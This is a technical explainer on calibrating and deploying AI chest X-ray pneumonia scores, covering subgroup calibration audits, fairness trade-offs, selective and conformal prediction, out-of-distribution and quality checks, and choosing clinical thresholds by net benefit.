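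These recommendations do not transfer directly to a pneumonia score. Roschewitz and colleagues calculated ECE on confidence, which understates the error introduced by a more cautious score when a disease is rare. For example, if a patient's correct risk is 1.2%, a temperature of 1.5 turns it into 5%. The model's confidence that the patient is healthy falls only from 98.8% to 95%, but the predicted risk is four times the actual risk. A hospital with a low prevalence would also need to correct the intercept, which requires local cases or at least a good estimate of its own prevalence.

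### Patient groups within one hospital

A model can be well calibrated across all of a hospital's patients and still be wrong about the risk for large groups of them. Suppose it gives 1,000 people a score of 0.20, and 200 of them have pneumonia. Of the 1,000, 500 are over 65, and this older group has 150 of the 200 cases. The point on the reliability diagram is on the diagonal, but the actual risk is 30% for the older patients and 10% for the younger ones. No overall measure of calibration can detect these errors, because they cancel out.

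The simplest remedy is to draw a separate diagram for each group. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues did this for models built on MedCLIP, but some groups had very few positive images. For an enlarged heart, the model was overconfident to about the same degree on X-rays from two makes of scanner, each with more than 900 positive test images. For a collapsed lung in the same Spanish collection, X-rays from one make of scanner had the worst calibration of all, but only 4 of its 10,970 test images were positive. They found no difference in calibration between women and men, but with only 26 positive images of women and 56 of men, they could have missed a considerable difference. They did not examine pneumonia, age or ethnicity.

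Pedersen and colleagues also compared patients with and without a chest drain, a tube used to treat a collapsed lung. A network can learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease, and then underestimate the probability of disease in patients who have not yet been treated and most need a diagnosis. In an earlier study that they cite, a DenseNet-121 had an AUROC of 0.940 for collapsed lung on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without one. The gap was much smaller for the MedCLIP model (0.840 and 0.812), which was overconfident in both groups and slightly better calibrated when there was a drain. This comparison is uncertain because software had labelled the drains in patients without a collapsed lung. The researchers checked five of these images and found a drain in three that the software had marked as having none.

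Checking groups one at a time requires someone to guess which groups matter. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, propose an audit that finds them from the data:

1. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, learns to predict the outcome from the patients' recorded features, using a sample set aside for this purpose.
2. Patients whom many of the trees sort into the same final branch are similar in the ways that matter for the outcome. The method gathers them into groups called pockets.
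3. In a separate sample, the audit calculates the average predicted risk minus the observed frequency for each pocket. A positive value means that the model overestimates the risk there.
4. Within each pocket, it compares this error between two demographic groups, such as women and men.

The confidence intervals account for the number of groups tested, because searching through many groups would otherwise turn up errors by chance. A second set of groups, which gives the most weight to the strongest individual predictors, catches errors that the forest would obscure.

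Comparing patient groups on similar X-rays helps show whether a difference in calibration comes from the type of X-ray or from something about the patients. Suppose a model overestimates risk by ten percentage points on every portable X-ray and is correct on all others. If 60% of older patients and 20% of younger ones have a portable X-ray, the average overestimate is six percentage points for older patients and two for younger ones. The model appears to be biased by age, but its error is the same for older and younger patients with the same kind of X-ray, so the hospital should correct the scores for portable X-rays. If the gap remained among patients with the same kind of X-ray, the hospital would have to look for a cause related to age itself.

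Modenesi and colleagues analysed synthetic data based on a well-known study of an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care. After converting its score into a prediction of chronic illness, they detected no overall error. But the score underestimated illness in a subset containing a third of the data and overestimated it elsewhere. Black patients were over-represented in that subset, and a gap between Black and white patients also remained within it. They also found that a widely used intensive care score for the risk of death predicted more than twice the observed mortality in a low-risk subset containing half of the stays. In two recalibrated chest X-ray classifiers, they again found local errors that cancelled out, leaving no detectable overall error. Recalibration on the whole population corrects the average error, so it doesn't protect against local errors that cancel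 out.

In simulations, the audit located errors planted in one demographic group better than the strongest alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios. It did worse when the error was unrelated to the outcome. An X-ray scanner that distorts the scores but is used equally for sick and healthy patients causes this type of error, so a hospital should still draw a separate diagram for each scanner.

The audit also needs many patients. Modenesi and colleagues test a pocket only if each group in it has at least 100 people, with at least 10 expected cases and 10 expected non-cases. At a prevalence of 1.2%, each group would need more than 800 patients to have 10 expected cases, so comparing two groups across five pockets would need over 8,000 in the final sample alone. At Mount Sinai's prevalence of 34.2%, the minimum of 100 people per group would be enough.

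### Equal calibration and equal error rates

For fairness, a hospital may want a model to be calibrated within each patient group, so that a score of 60% means the same chance of pneumonia in every group. It may also want equal error rates, so that the model misses the same share of sick patients and flags the same share of healthy patients in each group. Modenesi and colleagues cite a known result that a model generally cannot do both unless the groups have the same prevalence of pneumonia or the predictions are perfect. More data would not remove this limit, even if the supply were unlimited.

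The conflict appears in an invented example with two groups of 1,000 patients, a threshold of 0.50 and only two possible scores, 0.10 and 0.60. In both groups, 10% of the patients given a score of 0.10 have pneumonia, as do 60% of those given 0.60.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a score of 0.60 | 200 | 600 |
| Patients with a score of 0.10 | 800 | 400 |
| Patients with pneumonia | 200 | 400 |
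| Sensitivity | 120 of 200 (60%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 of 800 (10%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |

The model misses 40% of pneumonias in younger patients and 10% in older ones, and a healthy older patient is four times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy younger one. Both differences arise because more older patients are at high risk and so score above the threshold, whether or not they have pneumonia. They don't come from errors in the scores.

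A little algebra shows why the gap cannot simply be engineered away. Let π be the prevalence in a group, t the sensitivity, f the share of healthy patients flagged, and v the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are ill. Of all the patients in the group, a share π × t are ill and flagged, and a share (1 − π) × f are healthy and flagged, so

v = π × t / (π × t + (1 − π) × f)

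Solving for f gives

f = t × [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − v) / v]

If a model has the same positive predictive value and sensitivity in two patient groups, but pneumonia is more common in one group than the other, its false positive rate must differ between them. The exception is a model that never produces a false positive, which has a positive predictive value of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group.

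A hospital could set separate thresholds for the two age groups. This would leave the scores calibrated and could equalise either the sensitivity or the rate of false alarms, but the hospital would treat two patients with the same risk differently because of their age. Modenesi and colleagues audit calibration because decisions are based on the predicted value itself. That is a good reason when a doctor reads the number and weighs it with other evidence, but a weaker one when software only raises or withholds a flag, because a patient whose pneumonia is not flagged does not benefit from a well-calibrated score that nobody sees.

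Calibration by group also inherits any bias in the labels. The care-management algorithm was approximately calibrated across racial groups for the cost of care, which it was built to predict. At the same level of illness, Black patients incurred lower costs, so the score understated their needs, and a check against costs could not reveal this. Labels mined from reports could hide the same kind of error. Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups have pneumonia, but the reports record 90% of the cases in one group and 60% in the other. A model perfectly calibrated to these labels would give the groups average risks of 9% and 6%, and a separate reliability diagram for each group would show good calibration.

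## Models that decline to answer or refer the case to a clinician

A calibrated score near 50% is useful because a doctor can respond by looking for more evidence in the patient's history or a CT scan. But a model may receive an image unlike any it was trained on, such as a knee X-ray, or a side view when it was trained only on frontal views. It still returns a score, which can be close to 0 or 1. Good calibration on ordinary chest X-rays is no evidence that the score is reliable for such an image.

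If pneumonia has a prevalence of 1.2% and an X-ray contains no useful information, a calibrated model should return 1.2%, not 50%, and that score looks like a confident negative result. Software therefore needs separate safeguards for ambiguous and unsuitable images. Selective and conformal prediction deal with ambiguous images, while out-of-distribution detection and image quality checks are meant to catch unsuitable ones.

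### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, the software answers only if the model's confidence (the larger of s and 1 − s) reaches a cut-off, and refers all other cases to a clinician. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* plots risk against coverage for every possible cut-off.

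With an operating threshold of 0.5, the software is wrong about 20 of the 100 invented patients from the first section: 6 of the 60 who score 0.05, 8 of the 25 who score 0.40 and 6 of the 15 who score 0.90. A confidence cut-off of 0.80 refers the 25 patients in the middle group and lowers the error rate from 20% to 16%. But the software was right about 68% of those patients, and it still answers for the 15 high scorers, where it is right only 60% of the time. Platt scaling changes the three scores to 0.10, 0.30 and 0.62, so the high scorers now have the lowest confidence and are referred first. Recalibration can therefore change which patients are referred without changing their order by risk.

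Temperature scaling cannot change how a model ranks images by confidence when there are only two possible answers, but it can when there are more. In *Calibration of Medical Imaging Classification Systems with Weight Scaling*, Frenkel and Goldberger found that it reversed the order of confidence in 3% of image pairs from a skin lesion dataset.

Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, added a referral rule to a DenseNet-121 that detects four findings. Pneumonia is not one of the four, and the finding closest to it is consolidation. The team measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's score s, −s × ln(s) − (1 − s) × ln(1 − s), which peaks at 0.69 when s is 0.5, and withheld answers whose entropy exceeded a cut-off. The table gives their results for consolidation.

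| Source of the X-rays | Answers withheld | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 1.7% | 0.829, 0.830 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 25.1% | 0.807, 0.809 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 43.0% | 0.733, 0.680 |

On ChestX-ray14, the rule withheld 43% of the answers, and the model ranked the remaining images worse than it had ranked the full set. Poor calibration is a likely reason. The cut-off of 0.65 withheld answers with scores between about 0.35 and 0.65. If those scores were calibrated, at least 35% of the withheld images, or 15% of all images, would show consolidation, but only about 2% of the images in the combined collection do. When scores are this inflated, closeness to 0.5 is a poor guide to which cases are difficult. Aperstein and colleagues emphasise that the average AUROC over all four findings rose from 0.79 to 0.83 in a pooled comparison. The AUROC for consolidation fell from 0.87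 to 0.77.

Other systems need to refer fewer cases. *AT-CXR* (2025) tested a triage system for chest X-rays in which a large language model routes each case. At a 5% error rate, an ordinary ResNet-50 could answer only 59% of cases, though this varied by more than 20 percentage points between runs. The triage system could answer 98.9%.

When pneumonia is rare, a program that always answers "no pneumonia" answers every case with a low error rate but misses every pneumonia. A useful test of selective prediction therefore reports how many of the pneumonias among the answered cases the software missed.

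### Which patients are referred

Selective prediction often improves accuracy by keeping the easy cases. One test in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, which covers images from inside the throat and gut, kept only the 25% of cases in which the software was most confident. Accuracy rose from 0.683 to 0.852, mainly because the software kept images that were clearly normal and left experts to find most of the abnormalities. Sensitivity among the kept cases was only 0.611, so the software missed 39% of the abnormalities in them.

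*Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma Fail* reports the same result for liver tumours. Referring 30% of the cases reduced complete failures from 28.8% to 7.2%, but two-thirds of the referred cases had tumours smaller than 5 millilitres. A hospital that refers 30% of its cases will save less than 70% of its doctors' time, because the referred cases take longer than average.

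Even a perfectly calibrated model can also refer some patient groups more often than others. In the earlier example with two age groups, 60% of older patients and 20% of younger ones had a score of 0.60, and everyone else had 0.10. A confidence cut-off of 0.80 would refer only the patients with a score of 0.60, which is 600 of every 1,000 older patients and 200 of every 1,000 younger ones.

A more serious problem arises when a model is confidently wrong about one group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained a DenseNet-121 to detect fluid around the lung on X-rays from CheXpert. As with a collapsed lung, a network can learn to rely on the chest tube used to treat the condition. The model did worst on patients who had fluid but no tube or other device. Raising the confidence cut-off for answering improved average accuracy,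 but accuracy in this group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell.

Referring unsure cases to a clinician can lower a model's accuracy on the cases that remain. Suppose that, of 100 untreated patients with fluid, the model is confidently wrong about 60, confidently right about 10 and unsure about 30, of whom it classifies 20 correctly. Its accuracy is 30%. If the software refers the 30 unsure cases, accuracy among the other 70 drops to 14%, because the 60 confident mistakes remain. When Jones and colleagues used a training method that made accuracy similar across groups before any referral, referral improved the results for every group. That method requires developers to know which group each training image belongs to.

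### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set includes the true label. *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction, which has three steps:

1. The developer takes n labelled cases that were not used in training. For each one, the nonconformity is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
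2. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate α, sorts the nonconformities from smallest to largest and finds the k-th, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α) rounded up. This value is the threshold q.
3. For a new patient, the set includes every label whose nonconformity is at most q.

The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α

The coverage guarantee follows from ranking the nonconformity values. If the new patient comes from the same population as the n calibration cases, the patient's value is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 values. The chance that it is one of the k smallest is therefore at least k / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are not calibrated. A poor model also meets it, but returns larger, less useful sets. Huang and Razavian tested several types of medical image, including chest X-rays, and found that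 coverage reached the target in every test.

Suppose a hospital has 100 calibration cases and wants 90% coverage. The threshold is the 91st smallest nonconformity value, because 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, which rounds up to 91. If that value is 0.70, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. A patient with a pneumonia score below 0.30 gets the set "no pneumonia", one with a score above 0.70 gets "pneumonia", and anyone in between gets both labels, which in practice means referral. With only two labels, conformal prediction is a way to choose two cut-offs on the score. If the threshold is below 0.5, some patients get an empty set. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) allows for this, so each finding can be present, absent, both or neither.

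The 90% is an average over all patients. In this example, the sets might include the true label for 79 of the 80 patients without pneumonia but only 12 of the 20 with it, which is 91% overall but 60% for those with pneumonia. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found this pattern when testing on seven skin conditions. Coverage met the target overall and exceeded it for ordinary moles, but fell short for every other condition, including melanoma.

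Mondrian conformal prediction fixes this by calculating a separate threshold for each class. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the formula, which applies the second step within each class. For the 20 patients with pneumonia, k is 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, rounded up to 19. For the 80 without it, k is 73. If the thresholds are 0.95 for pneumonia and 0.40 for no pneumonia, the set includes "pneumonia" when the score is at least 0.05 and "no pneumonia" when it is at most 0.40.

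| Score | Set with one threshold | Set with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | No pneumonia | No pneumonia |
| 0.05 to 0.29 | No pneumonia | Both |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | Both | Both |
| 0.41 to 0.70 | Both | Pneumonia |
| Above 0.70 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |

With separate thresholds, the chance of wrongly clearing a true problem case is at most α, as *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) explains for checks on identity photographs. Here, at most 10% of patients with pneumonia would get the set "no pneumonia". However, many patients with low scores, usually the largest group, then have to be referred to a doctor. The method also needs at least nine positive cases. With fewer, k is larger than the number of positive cases, so a 90% guarantee is possible only if every set includes "pneumonia". At a prevalence of 1.2%, finding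 nine positives takes about 750 X-rays.

No version of conformal prediction can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual patient without further assumptions about the data, according to proofs cited in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

The guarantee also holds only on average across the calibration sets a hospital might have collected, and a hospital normally collects only one. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) repeatedly calibrated a classifier of tissue images with a target of 90%. With ten cases per calibration, true coverage was below 85% in 19% of the calibrations. By their formula, the chance of such a shortfall is about 5.5% with 100 cases, and about 18% for the pneumonia threshold in the example, which depends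 on only 20 patients.

The guarantee fails if new patients differ from the calibration cases. In the example with one threshold, raising the prevalence from 20% to 50% would lower coverage from 91% to 79%, even if the images within each class looked the same. Separate thresholds would protect against this change, but not against a change in the images. Mehrtens and colleagues found that coverage dropped below the target on tissue slides from other hospitals, and that recalibrating with 1,000 local images restored it. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for kidney disease with a target coverage of 90%, but coverage on data from another source was between 21% and 25%.

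Mehrtens and colleagues also warn against treating a set with a single label as a reliable answer. With 90% coverage, 80% of patients could get a correct single label, 10% both labels and 10% a wrong single label. But it's also possible that 90% get both labels and 10% get a wrong single label, so every single-label answer is wrong. They recommend selective prediction methods that guarantee accuracy among the answered cases. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) presents a method with a related guarantee, which kept errors within the chosen limit when selecting computer-written chest X-ray reports.

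High coverage is harder to achieve for whole reports than for single findings. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) used 196 X-ray studies for calibration and 97 for testing. Under its strict definition, a report was acceptable only if every extracted finding matched the reference, and the coverage targets for that definition were only 70% and 55%.

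### Bayesian networks and unfamiliar images

A Bayesian neural network has a range of plausible values for each weight, where an ordinary network has one fixed value. The software runs the image through the network many times, each time with different values drawn from those ranges. If the results disagree, the average prediction is less certain. In principle, the results should disagree most often for images unlike those used in training.

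Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, studied uncertainty estimates using 56,542 chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia, COVID-19 or no finding. They ran each test image through the network 80 times and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction. They also added a training penalty for confident errors and uncertain correct answers. On 8,483 test images, the penalty raised accuracy from 95% to 97%. Accuracy versus uncertainty (AvU), the share of cases in which the model is either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain, rose from 0.43 to 0.90.

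The rise in AvU from 0.43 to 0.90 does not show that the improved network flags its errors, because it could score 0.90 whether it flagged all of them or none. A model that is 97% accurate and always certain has an AvU of 0.97, although it never flags an error. The original network scored 0.43 because it classified at least half of all cases correctly but was uncertain about them. The difference in average uncertainty between wrong and correct answers is better evidence. Uncertainty was 0.45 higher for wrong answers, compared with 0.26 higher before the penalty.

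The accuracy figures are also doubtful because the network may have learned to recognise the dataset instead of the disease. The pneumonia images came from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the COVID-19 images from a third collection and the normal images from ChestX-ray14. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the image sources affected the results, and they do not present the results as evidence of diagnostic performance.

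They then tested whether uncertainty could identify images unlike the training data, known as out-of-distribution detection. They mixed the test images with 8,500 X-rays showing findings absent from training, such as a collapsed lung or a nodule. Uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.745. If uncertainty follows bell curves of equal width in both groups, a cut-off that wrongly rejects 5% of familiar images would catch only about 24% of the unfamiliar ones, and catching 90% would mean rejecting about 64% of the familiar ones. The unfamiliar images came from ChestX-ray14, like the normal ones, so a network that relied on the source could classify them as normal with high confidence. The recalibration step that produced this AUROC also raised the ECE on confidence from 0.006 to 0.010.

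Other detectors measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. In the same test, six versions of this approach had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.65. A developer can also train an extra "garbage" class on unsuitable images, as *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) did for another type of X-ray. This may not catch kinds of image the developer did not think to include.

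High published rates for detecting unsuitable images often come from easier tests. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for its input check, but the test used only 50 brain scans and 50 obviously unrelated images, such as photographs and X-rays. It did not include damaged scans or other kinds of brain image, which are harder to distinguish from suitable scans.

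Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert and tested it on three other X-ray collections. They grouped the images by their balance of coarse and fine detail, which depends partly on the scanner and image processing. The model often had a much lower AUROC on images with a rare balance than on the rest, but for two findings in the Spanish collection its AUROC was higher on the rare images. A detector that rejects every unusual image would therefore refer some that the model classifies well.

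### Image quality checks

Some images are unsuitable for simpler reasons, such as blur, poor contrast or the wrong view. Software can check for these before a model calculates a score, and the browser tool Chester also checks its input. The description stored in the file is not a reliable substitute for checking the image. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) found in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* that a standard description field stated the view in only 56.5% of files. Where it did, relying on it would have mislabelled a side view as a frontal one in 2.9% of cases.

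Selby and colleagues developed and tested a pipeline called AutoQC with 21,862 X-rays, one per patient, from 39 centres in seven countries. They used two large datasets for development and reserved three others for testing. AutoQC standardises brightness, removes printed text, crops the borders and marks poor images for review or exclusion. Its sensitivity for poor-quality images was only 34.0% (95% confidence interval 28.8% to 39.6%), with a specificity of 96.7%. Nearly all the poor images it missed had scratches or missing pixels, which were common in one of the test datasets. Without such images, sensitivity was 100% (97.0% to 100%), so the pipeline detects blur, low contrast and excessive borders well but does not reliably detect scratches or missing pixels.

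Even with a specificity of 96.7%, the check can reject more good X-rays than poor ones when most are good. If 50 of every 1,000 X-rays were poor, it would catch 17 of them and reject 31 good ones. The software that removes text from the images also painted over part of the lungs in about 0.5% of the X-rays checked, because it mistook jewellery or metal on clothing for text.

AutoQC took about 17 seconds per image on a server with 100 processors and a graphics card. Selby and colleagues designed it for preparing research datasets, where a radiologist can review the rejected images later. They did not test whether it makes pneumonia scores more accurate or better calibrated.

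## Thresholds and triage with hospital software

Once software has accepted and scored an X-ray, a hospital can use the score to put likely pneumonias first on the radiologists' reading list, or to flag or clear images automatically. A doctor can also weigh the score with the patient's symptoms and tests when deciding whether to treat.

Sorting a list requires only good discrimination, so a class-weighted CheXNet can do it as well as a calibrated copy, unless the list mixes scores with different calibration errors. If software places a pneumonia score of 0.6 above a collapsed-lung score of 0.4, the order makes sense only if both scores are on the same scale.

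Flagging requires a threshold that suits the local patients, but errors that don't move a score across it don't change who is flagged. If the threshold is 0.10, a patient who should score 0.60 but scores 0.90 is flagged either way.

A treatment decision requires calibrated probabilities, because the doctor has to combine the number with other evidence. Suppose the software displays 20%, and the patient then has a positive blood test of a kind that is three times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. The odds of pneumonia rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 43%. If the 20% was really a class-weighted score with b = 0.99, the probability was about 0.25% before the test and is about 0.8% after it. (Both calculations assume that the blood test and the X-ray err independently.)

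### From harms to a threshold

Let p be the probability of pneumonia, M the harm of leaving a patient with pneumonia unflagged, and F the harm of flagging a patient without it. Flagging a patient causes an average harm of (1 − p) × F, and not flagging causes p × M. Flagging is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, this gives the 10% threshold from the section on recalibration. A threshold of 5% means that a miss is 19 times as bad, according to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. Few doctors think in such ratios, and Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest the easier question of how many biopsies a doctor would do, at most, to find one dangerous cancer. A doctor who answers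 ten has a threshold of 10%. For pneumonia, the question is how many patients a doctor would treat with antibiotics to reach one who needs them.

The right threshold depends on what happens after the model flags an X-ray. If the X-ray only moves up the reading list, a false alarm makes other patients wait slightly longer, so a low threshold is reasonable. If the flag leads to antibiotics or a CT scan, the threshold should be higher. The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The drug is worth taking if the risk of a heart attack is 10% or more, because at 10% it prevents as many heart attacks as it causes side effects. If it prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

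These thresholds are all probabilities, so a hospital has to convert them before entering them into software that uses raw scores. With a class weight of 0.99, a displayed score of 0.10 means a probability of about 0.1%, and a probability of 10% corresponds to a score of about 0.92. A hospital that set the cut-off at a score of 0.10 would be treating a missed pneumonia as about 890 times as bad as a false alarm.

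### Net benefit at two prevalences

Net benefit puts misses and false alarms on one scale. If the software flags TP patients with pneumonia and FP patients without it, out of N in total, then at a threshold probability t

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

The factor t / (1 − t) equals F / M, so it converts false alarms into an equivalent number of detected cases. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one detected pneumonia. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero, so software is worth using only if its net benefit exceeds both zero and the net benefit of flagging everyone.

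The table shows a hypothetical model with an AUROC of 0.80, whose logits follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without pneumonia. The hospital flags everyone with a displayed probability of at least 10%. In two rows the model is calibrated for the hospital's own prevalence, and in two it uses a calibration from elsewhere.

| Prevalence at the hospital | Policy | Pneumonias flagged | Pneumonias missed | False alarms | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
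|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Model calibrated at 2% | 4 | 16 | 21 | 2 |
| 2% | Model calibrated at 30% | 19 | 1 | 691 | −58 |
| 2% | Flag everyone | 20 | 0 | 980 | −89 |
| 30% | Model calibrated at 30% | 287 | 13 | 494 | 233 |
| 30% | Model calibrated at 2% | 61 | 239 | 15 | 59 |
| 30% | Flag everyone | 300 | 0 | 700 | 222 |

With the wrong calibration, the model does harm in both hospitals. It produces so many false alarms where pneumonia is rare that the hospital would do better to switch it off, and it misses so many cases where pneumonia is common that flagging every patient would be better. The model ranks patients equally well in all four cases, and the prevalence formula alone would correct the calibration in both hospitals.

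*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives two checks for these failures. A model does better than flagging nobody exactly when its positive predictive value is above the threshold, and better than flagging everyone exactly when the disease rate among the patients it leaves unflagged is below the threshold. In the second row of the table, 2.7% of the flagged patients have pneumonia, far below 10%. In the fifth row, 26% of the unflagged patients have it. A hospital can run both checks by following up samples of both flagged and unflagged patients, without drawing a reliability diagram.

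The calibrated model's 16 misses among the 20 pneumonias in the first row are expected, because very few patients reach a 10% risk when only 2% are ill and the model is only moderately good. If the hospital finds 16 misses unacceptable, it considers a miss more than nine times as bad as a false alarm and should lower the threshold.

### What the percentage on the screen means

INSIGHT CXR, a widely studied product from the South Korean company Lunit, gives each finding an abnormality score between 0 and 100%. A Lunit brochure (2025) says the score is meant "to reflect the probability of the lesion presence". *Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes the scale as the probability that the AI determines a lesion is present. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted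 Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), which tested the product at a hospital in Singapore, radiologists saw an "AI-inferred probability" next to each finding. Neither research team checked whether the percentages matched observed frequencies.

The product does not list pneumonia among its findings. The closest finding is consolidation, so even a calibrated percentage would be the chance of consolidation, not of pneumonia.

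In *Automated identification of chest radiographs with referable abnormality with deep learning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured the calibration of a commercial product. They ran it on X-rays from 1,135 consecutive patients in their emergency department and compared its score with the presence of any abnormality that needed attention. The product ranked the patients very well, with an AUROC of 0.949, but overestimated their risk, with an average calibration error of 0.069 and a maximum of 0.179.

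They then fitted eight recalibration methods to 681 randomly chosen X-rays and tested them on the other 454, repeating the random split 1,000 times. All eight methods reduced the average error, to between 0.015 and 0.036, and six preserved the AUROC. Only five of the eight significantly reduced the largest error. Spiegelhalter's Z, a stricter statistic, tests whether the errors are larger than chance would produce in calibrated scores. Only the "recalibration constant" improved it significantly, and at least one other method made it worse. A few hundred local cases may therefore be enough to fit only a single added number. The test was also favourable, because the patients used for fitting and testing came from the same department.

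Scores can also be too low. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) studied a pre-commercial system at a university hospital in Munich. One radiologist read 200 inpatient and 200 outpatient X-rays and was told to mark every image that a sensitive program should flag. The paper reports no calibration measure, but it gives the sensitivity and specificity at three cut-offs for consolidation suspicious for pneumonia, which is enough to reconstruct a rough reliability diagram.

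| Software's score | X-rays | With consolidation | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.044 | 96 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.044 to 0.090 | 110 | 16 | 15% |
| 0.090 to 0.185 | 94 | 27 | 29% |
| 0.185 or higher | 100 | 59 | 59% |

In the two middle groups, consolidation was about twice as common as the scores implied. Part of the gap may come from the radiologist's generous standard, since a stricter reader would have marked consolidation on fewer X-rays. A hospital that wanted to act at a 10% risk of consolidation, as this radiologist defined it, would need a cut-off of roughly 0.05 on this system, rather than the developer's default of 0.185.

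### Choosing a cut-off for local patients

At the default cut-off, the Munich system detected 53.2% of consolidations in outpatients and 58.6% in inpatients. Rudolph and colleagues looked for better cut-offs by combining two sets of data. They estimated sensitivity from 563 X-rays that six radiologists had read, a collection with more disease than usual. They then ran the system on a full year of routine X-rays, 15,786 in total, to count the alerts each cut-off would produce. This step needs no labels, so any hospital with an archive can repeat it.

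For outpatients, lowering the cut-off from 0.185 to 0.090 raised the alert rate from 18.2% to 40.3%, and a cut-off of 0.044 raised it to 69.9%. The table shows the results of the radiologist's reading of the 200 outpatients as figures per 1,000, with the net benefit under two assumptions about how harmful a missed case is.

| Cut-off | Consolidations flagged | Missed | False alarms | Net benefit if a miss is 9 times as bad | Net benefit if a miss is 3 times as bad |
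|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.185 (default) | 125 | 110 | 100 | 114 | 92 |
| 0.090 | 190 | 45 | 245 | 163 | 108 |
| 0.044 | 230 | 5 | 540 | 170 | 50 |
| Flag everyone | 235 | 0 | 765 | 150 | −20 |

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the default cut-off is worse than flagging everyone. If it is three times as bad, the default beats both flagging everyone and flagging nobody, but a cut-off of 0.090 would be better. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues describe this situation for miscalibrated models in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*. They argue that researchers should consider recalibration whenever it could meaningfully improve decisions, even when a model already beats both simple policies. The figures in the table rest on only 47 outpatients with consolidation, so the small difference between 163 and 170 means little.

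Rudolph and colleagues did not choose their cut-offs by weighing harms. They lowered the cut-off until one more percentage point of sensitivity would have raised the alert rate by more than one point. This sounds like a compromise between detection and workload, but it has an odd property. Let π be the prevalence, and suppose that a lower cut-off raises sensitivity by one point and the share of healthy patients flagged by k points. The alert rate then rises by

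π + (1 − π) × k

which is more than one point exactly when k is more than one, whatever the prevalence. Within a single population, the rule therefore selects the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. That is Youden's index, the traditional criterion that Rudolph and colleagues criticise for ignoring prevalence. Their cut-offs differed from Youden's because the sensitivity and the alert rates came from different groups of patients.

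Choosing a cut-off by Youden's index also implies a judgment about harms. The cut-off falls where the probability of disease equals the prevalence, π, which treats a miss as (1 − π) / π times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is about 3.3 at a prevalence of 23.5% and about 82 at 1.2%, but a missed pneumonia is not 25 times worse in a hospital that sees fewer cases.

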